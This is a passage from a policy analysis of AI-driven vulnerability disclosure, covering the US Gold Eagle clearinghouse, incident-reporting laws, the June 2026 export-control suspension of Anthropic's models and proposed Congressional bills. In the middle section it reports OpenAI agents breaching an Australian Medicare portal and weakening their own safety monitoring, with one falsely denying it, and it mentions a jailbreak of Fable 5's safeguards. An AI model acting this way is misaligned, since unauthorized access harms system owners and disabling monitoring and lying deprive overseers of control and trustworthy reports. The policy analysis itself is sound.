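The choice of the Treasury surprised many specialists. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which gives the department some claim to the role. But Katie Moussouris, a co-author of the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive in August that coordination depends on trust. Researchers and vendors have spent decades building that trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, but they have neither with the Treasury.

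The government has not named the companies involved. Anthropic has said it would take part, and a White House official said Gold Eagle would use Mythos to look for flaws. The White House mentions open-source partners without identifying them. Formreader's maintainer therefore can't find out which companies might see a report about Formreader before a patch exists.

### One report's path

Suppose a researcher reports the Formreader flaw to the government as well as to the maintainer. Officials have explained only parts of Gold Eagle's workflow, but those parts and CISA's standing procedure show reasonably well how the government would handle the report.

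1. The researcher submits a form. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product, the version, a technical description, the conditions an attack needs and the tools used. Anyone can report, and a pseudonym is enough.
2. Automated tools and AI models analyse the report and check whether the flaw is real.
3. The system looks for duplicates. If an OpenAI model has already found the same missing length check, the maintainer should get one report instead of two.
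4. Engineers from industry and government rank the flaw against the others and help to work out a repair.
5. The clearinghouse passes the finding to the maintainer and, once there is a patch, helps to spread it. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, users get time to install the patch before the agency publishes a CVE record and an advisory. If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish 45 days after it first tried to make contact, whether or not a patch exists.

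According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official told reporters in July that administrators were still building the last step, a way to share details of flaws without leaking them. Gold Eagle also cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

Removing duplicates is probably the most useful of these steps for a maintainer, but it works only on reports that pass through the system. Moussouris points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. Validation may matter less than the order's drafters expected. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from nonsense, and Anthropic's high confirmation rate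 supports this.

A central ranking of patches also cannot suit every organisation. CISA tells federal agencies to rank updates by four criteria, and Moussouris argues that at least two of them depend on the organisation. A patch for Formreader may be urgent for a clinic that accepts uploaded forms from strangers but trivial for an office that scans its own paper. Gold Eagle can therefore rank flaws for a maintainer to repair more reliably than it can rank patches for every user to install.

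CISA's deadlines may also conflict with those of the AI companies. From January, Anthropic will normally disclose a serious flaw after 30 days, while CISA will wait at least 45 days if the vendor is unresponsive. If both handle the Formreader report, Anthropic could disclose the flaw before the extra time CISA meant to allow has run out.

The clinic learns nothing until the advisory appears. It also cannot judge whether the clearinghouse works, because the White House gave no figures at the launch for reports received or flaws repaired. Moussouris urged the government to record how long patches took before Gold Eagle, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

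### What has changed since July

On 14 August CISA published a fact sheet describing Gold Eagle as software that receives, checks and deduplicates AI-generated vulnerability reports in bulk. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the agency presented it as a supplement to private efforts and told people with ordinary reports to keep submitting them as before.

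Gold Eagle had relied on VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC had hosted since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. On 17 September, CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT.

In August Moussouris warned that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. CISA now manages its own cases, so the main doubt is now whether CISA has enough staff. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the administration has hollowed out the agency, and would rather restaff it and rebuild its relationships than create a new programme. Automation can sort reports, but human review will probably still limit how quickly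 they are handled, as it does at Anthropic.

A national clearinghouse may receive few reports. Lorenc expects people to use it when a flaw needs national coordination, and otherwise to go straight to the vendor. The order does not require Anthropic to send Gold Eagle copies of the thousands of reports it makes to maintainers. Private programmes also compete for the same reports, including Akrites (the joint response team for open-source projects), Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, a service from IBM and Red Hat. Stamos sees these programmes as proof that the government has no need to step in, but Moussouris thinks a well-run clearinghouse could connect them.

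Meanwhile, Kovacs (2026) reported in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that CISA would stop issuing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities on 28 September. The agency wants organisations to concentrate on the flaws that pose a real risk, which is sensible advice for anyone facing thousands of them. But small organisations lose a free summary, and Gold Eagle has published no results that could replace it.

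### A liability shield that expires on 11 December

Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators and customers' lawyers. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems gives a regulator evidence of poor security, and a customer's lawyer might want the same document.

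The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) exists to reduce that fear. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the act shields companies from liability when they share information about threats and defences, and offers antitrust protection, confidentiality and some protection from regulators. A White House official said in July that without the act Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

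The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In early November, banks, utilities and other industries were still asking Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

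If the act lapsed, it would still cover what companies did before its expiry, but protection for new reports would be in doubt. Wiley Rein suggests that contracts between Gold Eagle and its participants could provide some protection, but a contract can't stop an outsider from suing. A company deciding in early December whether to join would have to plan around legal protection due to expire within days.

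### Reports that the law requires

Voluntary sharing fails when a company has more to lose than to gain by disclosing what it knows. Four laws make disclosure mandatory in some cases, and the table is based on their texts.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident": catastrophic harm; theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate public authority in an emergency | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
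| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties in force since September 2026 | A flaw in a digital product that attackers are already exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72; for a flaw, a final report 14 days after a fix is available | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Affected users hear from the manufacturer; the flaw can enter a public database after a fix |
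| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | A product maker learns of a flaw in its product, exploited or not | 2 days | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Usually nothing before a fix; the maker must tell users how to protect themselves |

The California and New York laws regulate what AI models do, while the EU and Chinese laws regulate flaws in products. None of the four generally requires Anthropic or OpenAI to tell a government about flaws their models find in other people's software. A voluntary system such as Gold Eagle is the main official channel for reporting those flaws.

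The number of unpatched flaws a government knows about depends partly on what triggers the duty to report them. Under the EU act, Formreader's unpaid maintainer would have no manufacturer's duty to report the flaw, but a company selling a product that contains Formreader would have to report it after learning that attackers were exploiting it in that product. Although some attackers already know about a flaw by then, more than 50 security specialists objected in a 2023 open letter that a 24-hour rule would give dozens of agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. The final law lets national response teams delay sharing a report when sharing it would be dangerous.

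China's rule is much broader because it applies before any attack. It also affects foreign finders. If Anthropic privately tells a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw that Claude found in its product, the manufacturer has two days to tell the ministry. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher couldn't lawfully send the same finding to Gold Eagle.

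### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

The American laws concentrate on disasters, but in 2026 OpenAI had a series of smaller incidents with its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June one of the agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

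No law in the table seems likely to have brought the news sooner. SB 53 was in force, but a breach with minor effects falls far below its threshold for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would also have had to report if the agent had deceived it in a way that materially raised the risk of such a catastrophe, but there is no public sign of that. Even then, the report would have gone to an office in California, with no duty to tell Australia. New York's law has a shorter deadline, but it was not yet in force and has much the same threshold. The European and Chinese rules place duties on whoever made the portal's software. Gold Eagle wouldn't have helped either, since it takes reports of flaws, and Wiley Rein notes that active incidents belong in other channels.

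Australia's own data-breach law requires an organisation to notify the regulator and the people affected when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. But that duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. OpenAI was better placed to know what its agent had done.

Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to California's trigger. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. SB 53 applies only if the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI makes that judgement first, and because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't see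 how it decided.

A more useful rule for the Medicare case would require developers to warn the owner of any system their agents enter without permission. The usual argument for delay is weak here because the owner is the one who can check the logs and fix the vulnerability. The owner might want public disclosure delayed until it has done so, but it has no reason to want its own warning delayed.

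Such a rule would also have to require developers to keep and review records. Most deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that seldom checks its agents' activity could report long after a breach and still meet the deadline. The three months between the breach and the warning may include time before OpenAI noticed anything. Developers could also flood small organisations with warnings about harmless contacts, which is a reason to require reports only of access that the owner hadn't allowed.

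OpenAI published 19 cases, probably more than any of these laws required, which is the best evidence for leaving disclosure to companies. But the Australian government had to wait until September, which is evidence against doing so. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames recent testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, and suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. Reports from several companies would at least show whether the companies keep making the same mistake.

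### Why a government might coordinate better

The case for governments receiving and coordinating vulnerability reports starts with their ability to see threats that firms can't. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign military is collecting ways into water utilities, or that a criminal gang has moved from banks to hospitals. A software maker couldn't learn this by looking only at its own code. Police and response agencies also hear from victims who never speak publicly.

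This knowledge helps only if it changes what people repair. Suppose the government learns that a gang is probing scanned-form software. Formreader's maintainer has 40 reports waiting and no way to tell which flaw attackers will try first. A warning that moves the file-name flaw to the top of the list could help more than another ten findings. The government can often protect its sources, because it doesn't have to explain how it knows. But the maintainer can't check the reason for the ranking, so the government needs the maintainer's trust.

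Supporters also argue that a government can warn everyone. Project Glasswing's partners don't have to share what they find, and private clearinghouses mainly serve their members and customers. A public agency has a duty to people who aren't its customers. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that sharing could help local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves. Lorenc, who runs one of the rival private efforts, also thinks that telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it is an important role for government.

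Finally, the people warned must be able to act, and the case is weakest on this point. Moussouris argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck, and a clinic with no security staff can ignore a government advisory as easily as a vendor's. Section 2(c) of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and services, including access to frontier models where appropriate. If that help gives them people who install patches, Gold Eagle's warnings will become far more valuable. Otherwise, most of the benefit will go to large organisations that already track vulnerabilities.

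### Defence and offence in the same government

The government that receives a report may also want to break into somebody's computer. The objection to giving it a central role rests on four claims:

- Some agencies use unpatched flaws for espionage or attack.
- Those agencies can see the reports that finders send for defensive purposes.
- They will sometimes delay a repair, or use the flaw before it arrives.
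- The harm to ordinary users outweighs what the government contributes to defence.

Governments use software vulnerabilities themselves. In 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used a Windows exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw after losing control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the patch, so the NSA wasn't solely to blame, but earlier disclosure would have given them years to install it instead of two months.

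The United States manages this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public submits it for review. A board with members from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the CIA, weighs the value of using the flaw against the danger of leaving it unpatched. The board votes if it can't agree, and it reconsiders each flaw it keeps secret at least once a year. The NSA provides the secretariat.

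Its results are hard to judge. The first public figures, for the 2023 fiscal year, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had kept secret after reviews in earlier years. They left out how many it was still keeping secret, so the share disclosed can't be calculated. In 2015 the NSA put its historical disclosure rate at 91%, but didn't say how long it had used those flaws before disclosing them.

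According to CISA, flaws that people report through its disclosure programme don't go to the equities board, so the board can't vote to keep the Formreader flaw that the researcher sent in. This is a real protection, and it answers the crudest version of the objection to Gold Eagle, in which a finder's report goes straight into an arsenal.

The exemption leaves two gaps. First, Section 2(d) directs the clearinghouse to discover flaws as well as receive them, and a flaw that government engineers find with Mythos isn't obviously an outside report. Second, the exemption covers whether the government discloses a flaw, but not what an agency may do with it while the maintainer writes the patch. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, among other bodies, and sets no limit on how the NSA may use what it sees. If repairs take two months, as they did for PHP, an intelligence agency would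 have that long to exploit the flaws. A published rule barring intelligence use of any report before the flaw is patched would address both gaps, though outsiders would still need someone to check compliance.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government raise a more serious version of the same question. Officials have pressed for a faster move to the newer standards, as a defender would. But an intelligence agency would also be interested in a weakness in encryption that others still use, and the public cannot tell whether any agency is exploring it.

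### The evidence from China

China's rules make vulnerability reporting compulsory, and the recipients include intelligence services. In *Sleight of Hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how reports pass from the industry ministry to the national response centre and then to partners, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs foreign espionage. Microsoft (2022) noted in its *Digital Defense Report* that China-based attackers had used more previously unknown flaws during the first year of the rules, and considered the rules a likely reason.

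There is better evidence of where the reports go than of what effect they have. Microsoft observed attacks but couldn't tell whether a given exploit came from a compulsory report. The numbers might have risen anyway, because China's hackers were becoming more skilled and companies were getting better at noticing such attacks. Still, the ministry cares about being told early. After an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4Shell vulnerability to Log4j's maintainers in November 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government.

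Supporters of Gold Eagle can point out that it is voluntary, that finders can still write to the maintainer first, and that CISA's exemption is public. The comparison still shows that where a report can go inside a government matters more than the stated purpose of collecting it, but given these differences, it doesn't show that an American clearinghouse would pass reports to the NSA. Gold Eagle's rules on where reports can go are largely unpublished.

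AI has changed the argument on both sides. When only a few experts could find a flaw, an intelligence agency could hope that nobody else would. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, estimated that others found about 6% of such flaws each year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, put the rate at 15% to 20% the same year. Both estimates predate models that find flaws by the thousand, which make keeping a flaw for years more reckless than it was. A steady supply of new flaws, each useful for a few weeks, might suit an intelligence agency just as well. But an agency with a strong model of its own can find them without reading anyone's reports, which makes the clearinghouse less tempting.

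### A store of unpatched flaws

Foreign spies and criminals could steal the reports even if no American agency misused them. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot" because a thief could break into it once instead of attacking each project separately.

The agencies in charge have had recent security failures. In November the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline after a hack, and at the time of the report it had not disclosed what the attackers might have seen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). The hack has no known connection with Gold Eagle. Moussouris also notes that CISA left keys to some of its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

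Companies' private databases of unpatched flaws can also be breached. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013. Anthropic would hold its own backlog of unpatched flaws even without Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse adds a second copy of whatever it receives and combines flaws from companies that would otherwise keep separate lists.

How much a thief could steal from a clearinghouse depends on how long reported flaws stay there unpatched. If 100 reports arrive each week and each flaw stays unpatched for ten weeks, the clearinghouse holds about 1,000 usable flaws. Cutting that time to two weeks would reduce the total to 200. A shortage of analysts is therefore a security problem, and a clearinghouse that attracts many reports before it can process them would be more dangerous than a small one.

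The government could also store less of each report. FLARE-AI forwards reports and by default stores no copy, though a system that has to recognise duplicates needs to keep some record. The government could keep a short description of each flaw and delete the working exploit once the maintainer has it. A thief would then have to recreate the exploit, though with current AI models that might not take very long. A non-profit coordinator would avoid the conflict with espionage, but its list of unpatched flaws would be just as attractive to thieves.

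## Government power over who may use a model

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide who may use their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government overrode one of those decisions, and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable to all users three days after launch.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Senior officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

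At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model in any country. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

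The suspension cut off even companies with only American staff. It also affected people who had never opened Claude, because companies build such models into other products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check their sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the suspended models.

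Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. Bove reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's partners, including those abroad.

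### Is access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company of a new licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

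A Reuters story in the Miami Herald confirms that Lutnick gave this second danger as his reason. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern had some factual basis, given what the models can do. But a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, was unprecedented.

The larger legal problem is whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. A person using Fable 5 sends text over the internet and gets text back. They never receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Those opinions were still on its website in June, while Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

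Commerce's best reply is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access to it resembles transferring technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would persuade a court. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, so treating possible distillation more strictly would be odd.

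Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, but that did not settle whether it had the power to impose them. Mayer Brown warns that Commerce's reading of its powers, if correct, could apply to many companies that sell AI tools over the internet, particularly tools that look for software vulnerabilities.

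### What each side could show

The government put little evidence on record. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had described the bypass only verbally by the evening of the order. Anthropic had seen a demonstration, as well as a report it believed had prompted the order. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known.

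Over the next two weeks Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had written. The Kimi result bears on Lutnick's stated fear because, if it is right, a Chinese intelligence officer who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done everything in the report with a Chinese model.

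Anthropic ran this comparison itself, on the flaws that happened to be in the report. The results are good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, but they don't show how much the same technique could have achieved against harder targets. Anthropic says the demonstration exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The Commerce Department issued its order because the original safeguards had failed, but Anthropic says that testers from CAISI, the department's own AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and found both extraordinarily strong.

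Anthropic never accepted that the finding justified a recall. It argued that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop nearly all new releases, since no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak. It nevertheless gave ground in several ways:

- It trained a new classifier to block the technique.
- It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers.
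- It promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on misuse before publication.
- It offered computing power for government testing and research, and agreed to take part in what became Gold Eagle.

Some of these promises extended work that was nearly two years old. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than fixing a jailbreak. Outsiders can't tell which promises the security problem required and which Anthropic made to get its product back on sale.

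### Who was heard

The government listened to Amazon before the order, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on the Monday after it. Nobody is known to have consulted the customers, the foreign employees, or the defenders abroad who were using Mythos 5 to search their own systems.

Several of them made themselves heard anyway. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported a public appeal to the government on the ground that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans from the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know:

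- what technical evaluations lay behind the order, and who had carried them out
- whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested them to the same standard
- whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem first
- what would bring the models back, and who would decide

Six days after the event, four members of Congress also had to ask whether the department had followed the public notice procedure in the statute it relied on. These questions are ordinary ones for any official decision.

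None of these people was even consulted, in the sense used earlier, because no one asked for their views. The public read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit was the only outside intervention that could have compelled the government to act.

### Section 3 and testing before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order that dealt with the same subject by consent. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. It has four parts:

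1. Agencies maintain a classified set of tests that measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners.

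The 30 days run up to the first limited release, which may come well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March, government testers could have it from 30 January.

Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check why the NSA designated one model and not another. The fourth part matters just as much for access, since it lets officials help choose which organisations get a model early. The order does not require anyone to publish how they choose.

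Section 3 also cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence. But that limit applies only to Section 3, and Commerce soon imposed a licence under export law. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling the government who the partners were. The developer called this a "short-term step". It had just seen Fable 5 become unavailable, so it would have found the request hard to refuse.

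Government testers use early access to evaluate how much damage a model could do without safeguards and to measure how much effort it takes to bypass those safeguards. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, outside firms and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. CAISI later repeated such tests on the replacement classifier. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can forbid a release, but they can recommend fixes to the developer and warn their governments about risks.

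Testing of this kind catches some problems before attackers do, as the British institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 suggest. It can't catch them all, because a few dozen specialists have a month to test a model that millions of users can probe indefinitely. The government learned of Amazon's bypass within three days of launch, despite the many hours of testing.

Early government access to a model may help more after launch than before, because officials who already know the model can judge in a day or so whether a new report about it is alarming. It is unclear whether anyone asked CAISI's testers before Lutnick signed the letter, and the four House members were still trying to find out the following week.

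### The September accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The administration has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

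The accord adds a second review inside each company. It gives the government no new power over who may use a model, and a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine. Its signatories disagree about how much it settles. Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves room for later "laws or regulations".

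### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had three serious proposals to replace improvised orders with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table sets them beside the June directive.

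| | Who could block | By what test | Who examines the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Not disclosed |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Commerce Department | Danger, without binding federal safety standards; imminent catastrophic risk in the July version | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
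| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | Commerce secretary | Government safety standards; unacceptable danger | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |

MONITOR differs from the others in what happens when the government does nothing. Under an emergency power, a model goes on sale unless an official acts, so a slow or understaffed agency favours the developer. The same agency would hold up everyone under a licensing system, where a model stays off sale until an official approves it. A licensing decision also comes too early to deal with a case like June's. Regulators could have approved Fable 5 in good faith on 8 June and learned of the bypass four days later, so they would still need a way to withdraw approval.

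SAFE is the most ambitious of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, and so could halt a model before the standards for judging it were in force.

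The bills also have to define which models they cover. In July, FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Training compute is a crude measure of danger, since a model trained with less may be better at breaking into computers, but developers can work out in advance whether a model is covered. The NSA's classified threshold may track danger more closely, but outsiders can't predict where it falls.

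The proposals' supporters have said less about procedure. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" and says the emergency power would be for a "serious and immediate danger". It does not give a notice period, name an appeals body or specify what the government would have to publish. MONITOR would give developers a kind of notice automatically, because they would have to apply. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' blocking powers without discussing notice, appeals or public records. One of Anthropic's complaints in June was that the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern.

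Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state AI laws. An earlier Senate draft, described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would also have overridden them. None of the three December proposals displaces stronger state laws, so a developer that met the federal requirements could still have to comply with California's.

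### What the developers propose

Anthropic said on the night of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms:

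- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.
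- Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
- The law would override some state AI laws.

The dollar and casualty figures define how severe the harm must be, but lawyers would dispute how likely it must be, because that depends on the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose testers think a model has a 2% chance of enabling a $50 billion attack within a year. The expected loss is $1 billion, but a court could easily find that a 2% chance spread over a year is not imminent.

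Under this test, the government would probably have lost the argument over Fable 5, because it would have had to link a bypass that revealed minor flaws, which weaker models could also find, to an imminent catastrophe. This may mean that the June order was a mistake. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic answered that the bill reflects proposals it had promoted openly since June and that Congress should adopt them. A narrow power that courts will uphold could be more useful than a sweeping one that they may strike down, so the comparison with present law depends partly on the question Legion LegalTech raised.

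Hashim and colleagues report that in early December OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Such standards could support any of the three bills, and the call to keep people in control leaves open which people could halt a release.

Another option is to make testing compulsory without giving the government a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint in which CAISI would have to test each frontier model and developers would be liable for severe harm. The institute notes that the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. It also questions the plan to create a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine and government testers might be quicker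 and more independent.

### The case for a power to block

The argument for government power over who may use a model begins with the people whom the model affects but nobody represents when a company sets its launch date. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a clinic, the patients whose records are stolen never agreed to the developer's terms and could not have chosen a safer model. Patients also benefit when defenders use the same model to find flaws, so blocking access is not always in their interest.

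The developer also judges the safety of its own product. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic decided that Fable 5 was safe to sell, investigated the bypass and concluded that it was minor. Its conclusion may well be correct. According to a New York Times investigation cited by Basu, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media as an industry that Congress allowed to police itself, with bad results.

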